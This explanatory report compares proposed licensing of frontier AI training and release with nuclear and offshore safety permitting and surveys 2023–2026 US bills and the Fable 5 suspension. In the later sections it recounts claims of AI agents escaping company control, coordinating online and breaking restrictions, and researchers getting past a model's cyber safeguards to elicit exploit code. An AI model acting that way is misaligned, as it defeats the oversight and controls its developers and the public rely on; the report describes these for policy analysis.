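# Licensing AI training runs and releases on the model of nuclear and offshore safety regulation

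## What is a permission gate, and how do nuclear and offshore regulators use one?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Under proposed licensing rules, a company would need a public authority's permission before training, using or releasing one. The idea comes from industries where one accident can kill many people, mainly nuclear power and offshore oil and gas. Operators in these industries may not start a plant until a regulator has accepted their argument that it is safe, and nuclear operators need such approval before they build one.

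A permission gate is a point that an activity may not pass until an authority has agreed. A permissioning regime is a system of regulation made of such gates, in which a hazardous activity is unlawful until the regulator has accepted the operator's case for it. Most safety law doesn't require prior permission. A ladder manufacturer, for example, may sell its ladders without asking anyone, subject to general duties and standards, and the authorities step in with recalls, fines or prosecutions when something looks wrong. The state then has to find a fault and prove it, whereas under prior permission the operator has to persuade the regulator before going ahead. This is a heavy burden, including for operators whose plants would have been safe anyway, so prior permission makes most sense where the harm could be too large for any fine or damages to put right. The two approaches overlap, since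 an operator with every permission can still be prosecuted.

At a gate, the operator usually submits a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. A safety case has an objective (for example, that the yearly chance of a given accident stays below a stated figure), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer holds. Test results or a checklist of good practice are not enough on their own. The operator has to explain why the results show that the system is acceptably safe, to a reader who assumes it is unsafe until convinced otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry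 in 1965. Many industries have since adopted the method, though Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works. Practitioners mostly think it does.

### A nuclear power station, from licence to operation

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain. The largest project it is currently permitting in stages is Hinkley Point C, a twin-reactor power station that NNB GenCo, part of the EDF group, is building in Somerset.

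The first gate is the site licence. A licence is a standing legal permission to carry on an activity, with conditions attached. ONR grants a nuclear site licence to a specific UK-registered company for an identified site and does not license the reactor design (ONR, 2024). The main test in ONR's guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), is whether the company has the organisation and arrangements to manage nuclear safety on the site and comply with the licence. The applicant must also show that the site is suitable, but it can submit its full pre-construction safety report later. ONR could therefore license NNB GenCo in November 2012, more than four years before anyone poured safety-related concrete. The chief nuclear inspector at the time stressed that the licence was not permission to start construction (*EDF wins site licence to build first new nuclear power station*,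 The Independent).

That permission comes through the 36 standard conditions attached to every site licence. Three of them matter most here, and ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) gives their text:

- Condition 19 covers construction. The licensee must, where appropriate, divide the work into stages, and where ONR so specifies it may not begin, or move from one stage to the next, "without the consent of ONR".
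- Condition 20 covers changes to the design while building is under way. The licensee grades each change by its safety significance, and ONR can again require consent.
- Condition 21 covers commissioning, in which the licensee brings finished systems to life and checks them against the assumptions of the design.

A consent is the regulator's formal written permission for one specified step. Work waits for it at a hold point, a stage within a licensed activity at which work stops until the regulator, or a named authority inside the company, releases it. In October 2016 ONR specified two hold points for the first Hinkley reactor under condition 19(4), one before the first safety-related concrete and one before the concrete for the "nuclear island", the group of buildings around the reactor. NNB GenCo asked for the first consent that December, to build the technical galleries, which are mostly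 underground passages for services such as cooling water and electricity. The assessment in ONR's *Commencement of First Nuclear Safety Concrete at Hinkley Point C* (2017) covered the design and safety case, compliance with the licence, security, and 17 strands of work on whether the organisation was ready. NNB GenCo's board had to approve the step before the company applied.

ONR consented only to that step in March 2017. ONR (2017) noted that the consent did not cover all construction and that further hold points would apply up to the start of operation. The next step that needed formal consent was pouring a single concrete slab which, as ONR describes it, carries the reactor building, the fuel building and four divisions of electrical and safety equipment. ONR gave that consent in November 2018, according to *Hinkley Point C*, its page on the site.

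Consent differs in law from ONR's *agreement*, although the two words mean nearly the same in ordinary English. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), written for its inspectors, separates them by where the power comes from. Consent is a "primary" power. It stands in the licence conditions themselves, which rest on the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and a licensee that goes ahead without a required consent commits an offence. Agreement is usually a "derived" power: the licensee writes procedures for complying with a condition, and in those procedures it gives ONR the right to release certain hold points. This right has no statutory basis. If the licensee ignored it, ONR would have to consider its primary powers or other enforcement. (A few conditions also use "agree" as a primary power, for concessions such as a longer maintenance interval.)

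The first unit's pumping station, for instance, needed only ONR's agreement. This lighter form is the normal one. *LC19*, ONR's guide for inspectors on condition 19, says that most construction permissions rely on derived powers. In a still lighter form, an e-mail or the minutes of a meeting can release a hold point. Counting only formal consents would therefore miss many of the points at which ONR can stop the work, and would make its control look more statutory than it is.

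The reactor pressure vessel shows how the regulator decides what evidence to ask for and when. The vessel is a steel container about thirteen metres long that holds the fuel. Nobody can show that the consequences of its failure would be tolerable, so the safety case relies on stringent evidence about its materials, manufacture and inspection. Lifting an empty vessel into place releases no radiation, and in ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) the project inspector admits that ONR would probably not have used a formal instrument for the lifting risks alone. ONR used one because evidence from the factory was unfinished, including on earlier quality shortfalls at the manufacturer and irregular records at a Japanese forge, and because it wanted to publish the basis of its confidence. NNB GenCo had listed 20 open points when the vessel left the factory in France, and six still had work outstanding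 when ONR made the installation decision. ONR's specialists judged that none of these affected installation, deferred them to a test phase later in commissioning, and recommended consent.

ONR says it requires permission even for stages that are nearly harmless in themselves to prevent "the foreclosure of options". A flaw in a vessel that is still at the factory is only a commercial problem. Once the vessel is in the reactor building with pipes welded to it, the operator can argue that fixing the flaw would cost more than the safety gained is worth. An early gate lets the regulator judge the vessel before the operator can make that argument.

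Hinkley Point C has yet to pass its last permission gates. ONR's *LC21*, the inspectors' guide to condition 21, gives the typical order of commissioning as inactive (no radioactive material), trace active (a very small amount) and active (working quantities). ONR usually places hold points before nuclear fuel arrives on the site and before first criticality, when the chain reaction first sustains itself. The licensee may not operate the plant until it has completed the relevant commissioning and considered a safety case that covers every modification made since construction began. ONR can require the licensee to submit that safety case, and if it does, the plant may not operate without ONR's consent.

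### An offshore platform under the 2015 regulations

The British offshore regime is a response to the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed a North Sea platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations of 1992 made that compulsory. The present rules, the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, implement a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. The Health and Safety Executive enforces them jointly with the government's offshore environmental regulator.

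Suppose a company plans a new production platform. A separate petroleum licence covers the right to extract the oil, so the safety process begins with the design. The operator sends the regulator a *design notification*, which describes the chosen concept and how it will keep down the risk of a major accident. The notification needs no approval, but the regulator may raise concerns, and the operator must send it early enough to take account of them while the design can still be changed on paper.

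The operator submits the full safety case later, before production begins. In it, the operator describes the platform and its management system, identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluates the risks, and argues that its measures control them as the law requires. The regulator's specialists assess the case and send questions, and the operator revises it. The platform cannot lawfully operate until the regulator accepts the case. The operator must then follow the arrangements in the case and get the regulator's acceptance again before making a material change, meaning one large enough that the accepted case no longer covers it.

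Acceptance means the offshore regulator is satisfied that the measures the operator describes can control the risk if the operator carries them out as described. The regulator does not certify that the platform is safe or that every calculation is right. It also cannot vouch for what the crew will do later, so inspectors have to check that during operation. The duty of safety stays with the operator. Nuclear regulation works the same way. ONR reports that its specialist on the Hinkley vessel reached a favourable view "based on the areas sampled", and it leaves the licensee responsible for complying with every legal requirement on the site.

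The two regimes put their weight in different places. Nuclear regulation spreads binding decisions over many stages, whereas the offshore rules pair an early conversation about the design with one decisive acceptance before operation. What they have in common is probably the minimum for any gate worth having:

1. The permission has a defined object. "First nuclear safety concrete" at Hinkley meant a particular pour for particular structures, and both sides could tell whether it had happened.
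2. The evidence matches the stage. ONR did not ask for proof that the finished station was safe before it allowed the galleries, and it let some questions about the vessel wait for a later, named milestone.
3. The regulator can withhold permission and make the refusal stick. ONR may withdraw a consent, halt construction, or order any plant on the site to shut down, and work does not resume after such a halt or shutdown without its consent.

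### How developers make a frontier model, and where gates could stand

A developer starts by choosing the design of a neural network, gathering data and reserving computing time. In the first large training run, which engineers call pre-training, the network predicts the next fragment of text again and again, and after each batch of predictions the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A training run, in general, is any computation that produces or further trains a model's weights. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the total count of arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb puts that total at

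FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of text fragments processed).

Buhl and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with a trillion weights and 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, it would have processed about 17 trillion tokens. The developer chooses these quantities, so it knows the approximate size of a run before the run begins, but it does not know in the same way what the model will be able to do.

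A large training run takes weeks or months. Engineers save a copy of the model's weights at intervals so that they can restart after a hardware failure, and they can also run tests on these copies. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and adds skills through further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers or completed tasks. The developer tests the result for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards such as refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring.

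Staff at the company that made the model may already be using it by then. This internal deployment can happen before or without public release, and can include writing the company's own software or helping with its research. Release can mean a paid service over the internet, where the developer keeps the weights and can switch the model off, or publication of the weights themselves, which nobody can recall. After release, developers update the model with more post-training, new tools or changed safeguards. These stages can overlap, because developers test saved states while training continues and may use one version internally while still training the next.

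There are four places in this sequence where a permission gate could stand.

| Gate | What would wait for permission | What an assessor could examine | Nearest older equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The first large run | Plans for size, data and security; results from earlier models | Consent for first concrete; offshore design notification |
| During training | The next part of the run, or post-training | Saved model states | Hold points in construction and early commissioning |
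| Before internal deployment | Use by the company's own staff and systems | A working model, perhaps without its final safeguards | Fuel on site; active commissioning |
| Before release | Use by customers or the public | The model together with its safeguards | Consent to operate; offshore acceptance |

A licence for the developer could sit above all four, as the site licence sits above the Hinkley hold points, or a law could create a single gate with no standing licence.

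The last column is a loose fit, first because of timing. Under ONR's *LC20*, the inspectors' guide to condition 20, a licensee may adopt a design change during construction before fully justifying it, because the nuclear risk does not arise until active commissioning. The full justification must be ready before any radiological hazard enters the plant, a date everyone can foresee. A model gains its abilities gradually, during the first run and after it, so the date when the hazard begins depends on the hazard. Thieves could steal a capable saved state halfway through training. The company's own staff could misuse the model once it is deployed internally, while the public mostly could not do so until release. Someone worried only about misuse by the public could reasonably want a single gate at the end.

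Most writing on AI safety cases has focused on deployment. Buhl and colleagues take it as their main example, while noting that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. Feakins and colleagues think the emphasis on deployment is a serious mistake. Engineers in older industries develop the safety case from the start of design through to decommissioning. An aircraft engine is fit for service because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. On their view, a developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has shown much less than the term "safety case" implies. If they are right, a regulator deciding whether to permit a release would have to consider evidence from the earlier stages too, even if the law put no gate there.

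## Who has proposed licensing frontier AI, and at which stages?

Proposals to license frontier AI differ most in when a developer would first need permission. Some would require it before a large training run, others only before release, and a few would license the company as well. At the end of November 2026, none of these proposals was law in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued that June, set up voluntary government testing and made clear that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

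### Early proposals, 2023 to 2025

The best-known early request for licensing came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, wanted a safety review before wide deployment, similar to American drug approval. That September the subcommittee's two senior members, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Companies would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. This is closer to a nuclear site licence than to a consent, because the conditions cover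 how the company operates rather than a particular training run.

The fullest early treatment of the idea is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues. They saw three difficulties in governing frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and the abilities can spread quickly to other people. Their main proposals were safety standards, and registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing. They presented licensing as a way to enforce the standards, since penalties apply only after a breach. Developers would need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely and, potentially, to develop one.

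Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) turned this into a sequence. Salvador starts from what he calls approval regulation, a form of prior permission in which the regulator decides on the basis of experiments on the product itself. His models are the American regulators of drugs and aircraft. Applied to AI, the process would run as follows:

1. A filter removes projects that are safe enough to need no approval, so that only the largest enter the process.
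2. The regulator examines the project before training, and the developer may not begin large-scale training without approval.
3. Once a model exists, experiments on it have to demonstrate that it is safe.
4. The regulator decides on the results, and the developer may not deploy the model without a second approval.
5. Monitoring continues after deployment.

The comparison with drugs fits the second approval better than the first, because at the first there is no product to experiment on. Salvador lists the filter among the difficulties, along with deciding what a model must show to be ready for deployment, running reliable experiments, keeping the overhead down, and stopping companies from deploying without approval.

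ControlAI, a campaign group, went further in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. The plan proposes three licences, each required above a set threshold. Developers would need one before a large training run, and operators of large data centres would need one for their computing power. The third would be for anyone building on an approved model in a way likely to raise its abilities a great deal. Licensing data centres would give the regulator a second company to question about the same run, an option that most of the other early proposals lack.

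Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI ...* (2025) proposes introducing prior approval gradually. At first, developers would only have to notify the government of training runs above a certain size. Later rules would require a risk assessment before the run, then approval in advance, with a further check at release. Each step would build on the one before, so a government could go only as far as it felt confident. Belfield also proposes an international agency to check national AI rules, which he compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of civil nuclear sites. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This part of his comparison is with the control of nuclear weapons more than with the safety of power stations, because the inspectors check whether uranium has been diverted rather than whether a reactor could melt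 down.

Little of this survived in government policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the period when OpenAI openly advocated licences with the present, when the federal government has opposed even state attempts to regulate frontier AI. CSIS does find agreement on a milder measure, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The most demanding licensing bills of 2026 accordingly come from critics of the industry.

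### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Of the 2026 bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require permission at the earliest stage. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a system of approvals. Only the approvals work like licensing, because developers could not apply for permission under the ban or the pause.

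The ban covers superintelligence, which the sponsors have defined in two ways. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, raises the threshold to exceeding human performance across most domains. Both definitions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. The difference matters because a system that equals people at many tasks is much closer to what companies already sell than one that beats them at most. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to determine when improvement across enough abilities becomes unacceptable.

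The bill's second list of banned traits is more concrete. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Developers often can't tell before training whether a model will have these traits. The sponsors seem to expect this, since under their summary the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and, if necessary, supervise the destruction of a superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a developer to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

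The pause would come into force first. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust each year. (The hypothetical model in Buhl and colleagues' example, at 10²⁶, is ten times that threshold.) Until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. On that description, the pause has no fixed end, and its length would depend on how quickly an administration filled the posts and wrote the rules. An administration that disliked the law could end the pause early by writing weak rules.

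Accounts of the proposal agree that developers would need approval to release advanced models, but differ on whether they would need it for training. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans to the department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. If submitting plans were the only requirement before training, that step would resemble the offshore design notification, which needs no approval. Tom's Guide, however, reports that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and could lose it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, likewise describes a permit for work on advanced AI, and adds that the department would be entitled to complete access to a developer's digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres.

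These accounts are consistent if the developer holds a standing authorisation, submits a plan for each new system and gets approval for each release. This reading leaves open whether an authorised developer could start training once it had submitted its plan or would have to wait for an answer, which would depend largely on the department's rules. The difference is large in practice, because training would require approval of the plan only if the developer had to wait.

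Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets, and the sponsors speak of a "corporate death penalty".

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won majorities in the November elections. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and TechRadar reports that Sanders intends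 to reintroduce his then. Wilkins leaves open whether more moderate Democrats will support it, and President Trump opposes limits of this kind, so a Democratic Congress may not be enough to make it law.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview from mid-November, lists related plans from two other Democrats. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan proposes to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, and to set up an independent safety agency. Representative Ro Khanna of California, who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, reportedly plans his own bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place. The bill would also make company employees criminally liable for deploying unauthorised systems.

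### Bills that would gate release

The American AI Security Act is much narrower. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Commerce Department write the rules, in coordination with the Defense Department and others. Before first releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Some modified models would also need review. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

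Deployment would then generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The bill therefore requires permission to deploy, but this requirement is weaker than a nuclear consent because the developer may deploy anyway if the government does not finish its review in time. At Hinkley Point C, work had to wait if the regulator had not responded. Gottheimer wants the review to be compulsory because, he argues, voluntary testing can't substitute for national security oversight. He accepts that outside testing organisations help developers, but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill is before the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence.

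Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed a restriction at the same stage in 2025, in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose systems cross a set threshold of computing power would have to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. The U.S. Senate text prohibits developers from deploying a system unless they have met their obligations to the programme, which include handing over details of training and model design, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. That clause alone would not stop a developer that had complied from deploying a model that did badly in testing. The bill has not become law.

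Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would add a licence for the company. Her National AI Charter Act, modelled on the chartering of national banks, was released on 1 October 2026 as a framework and has not yet been introduced as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on smaller companies. Charters would need renewal every ten years. High-risk systems would also have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release.

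A company would need a charter to operate lawfully, and therefore to train a model, but once chartered it would not need separate approval for each run. The requirements for a charter are also broader than those for a nuclear site licence. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, its board would have to include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist, and it would have to bargain with its workers. Some of these requirements concern safety, while others serve aims such as competition and labour rights.

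Perhaps the plan's oddest feature is that it gives the largest decisions to Congress. Almost every frontier developer is worth more than $1 billion, so legislators would be deciding on the companies whose technical arrangements are hardest to assess. Broadband Breakfast notes that the plan does not define "AI company". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan, comparing AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which have long had to meet public terms before doing business.

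### Bills that would oversee developers without licensing them

The FRONTIER Act, the bill with the clearest bipartisan support, would not require permission at all. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original co-sponsors from both parties, and it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925.

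The July version of the bill would require large developers to register with the government, publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk, and undergo an independent audit every year. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the plan must cover decisions about deployment and internal use. Registration would identify developers to the government without giving it a chance to refuse them.

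The bill does allow the Secretary of Commerce to issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could apply at an earlier stage than the American AI Security Act does, since it covers training and internal use. But the burden would be on the government to notice the danger and make its finding while the work was going on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", with a strong enforcement power attached.

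In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. According to Trahan's office, it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

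Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a SAFE AI Act in the policy framework he released in July. According to Crowell & Moring, the act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify AI models, and would prohibit software meant to bypass safety controls. The test results could inform a licensing decision, but Crowell & Moring mention no requirement that developers wait for them before training or releasing a model.

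Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wants independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls this one of the most promising suggestions and says legislation is needed to bind every company to it. In October, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he asked for protocols and monitors to ensure that frontier models are safe while still in development. Monitors who evaluate and report risks cannot delay a training run unless the law gives that power to them or to whoever reads their reports.

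### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Date | Who must apply | Gates | Who decides | Status, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | 2023 | Frontier developers | Release; possibly development | Government licensing body | Research paper |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | September 2023 | Developers of advanced general-purpose models | Licence for the company, with testing before release as a condition | Independent oversight body | Framework only |
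| *Certified Safe* | 2024 | The largest AI projects | Before training; release | Regulator | Research paper |
| ControlAI | 2024 | Developers and large data centres | Before training; before major gains in ability | National AI regulator | Campaign proposal |
| Belfield | 2025 | Developers planning runs above a set size | Before training; release | National regulator | Research paper |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 2025 | Developers above a computing threshold | Release, on condition of taking part in testing | Department of Energy | Introduced, not law |
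| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Nobody; large developers register | None; emergency orders can stop training, internal use or release | Secretary of Commerce | House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | July 2026 | Not specified | None described; testing and verification | National Institute of Standards and Technology leads | Part of a policy framework |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Developers of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | Authorisation to develop; plans before training; release | Department of Artificial Intelligence | House and Senate committees |
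| National AI Charter Act | October 2026 | AI companies | Charter for the company; release of high-risk systems | Congress or a charter authority; federal approval for release | Framework only |
| American AI Security Act | November 2026 | Developers of covered foundation models | Release | NSA review, under Commerce Department rules | House committees |

Several proposals in the table have a gate before training and most have one at release, but none has a separate gate for internal deployment, which falls between the two. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use directly, through published plans and emergency orders. The Sanders-Casar bill's authorisation to develop might include conditions on internal use, but the sponsors' summary does not mention any.

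### Why begin before release?

Sanders and Casar base much of their case on failures that have already happened inside the companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies. Its longest account is of an incident at OpenAI in which over 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. It says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. None of this required a customer, so a review of only the product for sale could easily have missed how the company was running its agents.

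The sponsors also hold the companies to their own promises. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if its technology went beyond what it could operate safely, Meta said much the same, and Anthropic in 2023 promised to pause "the scaling" of models that outpaced its safeguards. The companies therefore accepted that they might have to stop during development. Casar objects to letting each firm make that decision based on its own tolerance for risk, which he says is not how any other industry works. Schiff explains that even sincere promises might fail because a company that slows down for safety risks falling behind competitors that don't.

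AI that does AI research is another reason to require a licence before release. Casar wants an immediate halt to AI that develops new AI in place of humans. A company could use such a model only in-house, to build a stronger successor, and a licensing requirement at release would never apply to it. Such a requirement would also come too late for a model stolen during development, a risk related to Anderljung and colleagues' worry about dangerous abilities spreading.

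These are good reasons to begin before release, but not all of them justify controls from the start of training. The runaway agents and automated research are reasons to control testing and internal use. The risk of theft is a reason to require security as soon as a model is worth stealing. The case for requiring approval before the first large training run is strongest for people who think, as Sanders, Casar and ControlAI do, that the model might be uncontrollable once it exists, so testing it afterwards would be too late. Someone who doubts this could still want early approval because, as ONR argues at Hinkley, a company will argue harder to keep something it has already paid for.

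Gottheimer's bill addresses a different worry, the misuse of models for weapons and cyberattacks. Outsiders would mostly be the ones to misuse a model, and at release the NSA would have a finished model to examine. A check at release would also leave research and training alone, which matters to critics who fear that slower development would weaken the United States against China. Casar acknowledges pushback, some of it from the tech industry, against any compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and shares Casar's fears, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

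## What government gates do AI models already pass?

No American law requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model, but in the summer of 2026 the federal government decided when the public could use new models from two companies. The European Union regulates the most powerful models but does not approve them in advance. China checks AI services before they open to the public, mainly for the content they produce.

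### The American order on voluntary testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Anthropic's announcement that April of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme. They had to develop classified benchmarks to test what a model can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the NSA would then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

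The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could ask whether a model still under development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days (down from 90 in a May draft) and help choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public might wait much longer.

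The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorizing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that under a voluntary scheme, major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

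The disclaimer applies only to the order's section on testing. Elsewhere, the order preserves departments' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### How Fable 5 went offline and came back

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers took part in thousands of hours of attempts to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch.

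On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model inside or outside the United States. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

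The government gave no specific reason in its letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If that is right, attackers could still get these capabilities from other models after Fable 5 was taken offline. But this is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the company had an interest in showing that the risk was small.

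An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* gave a broader reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which could take a few weeks. The official also said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, so on this account the directive compelled a pause that Anthropic had not agreed to.

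The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to future models and their safeguards.

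The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a vaguer account, writing that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Nobody outside these talks could tell how good the new safeguards had to be. A nuclear regulator also bargains over improvements before it gives consent, but it publishes the standards it applies.

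### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House asked it to limit the release. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. But if the official who spoke about Fable 5 was right, the government had probably already tried this with Anthropic.

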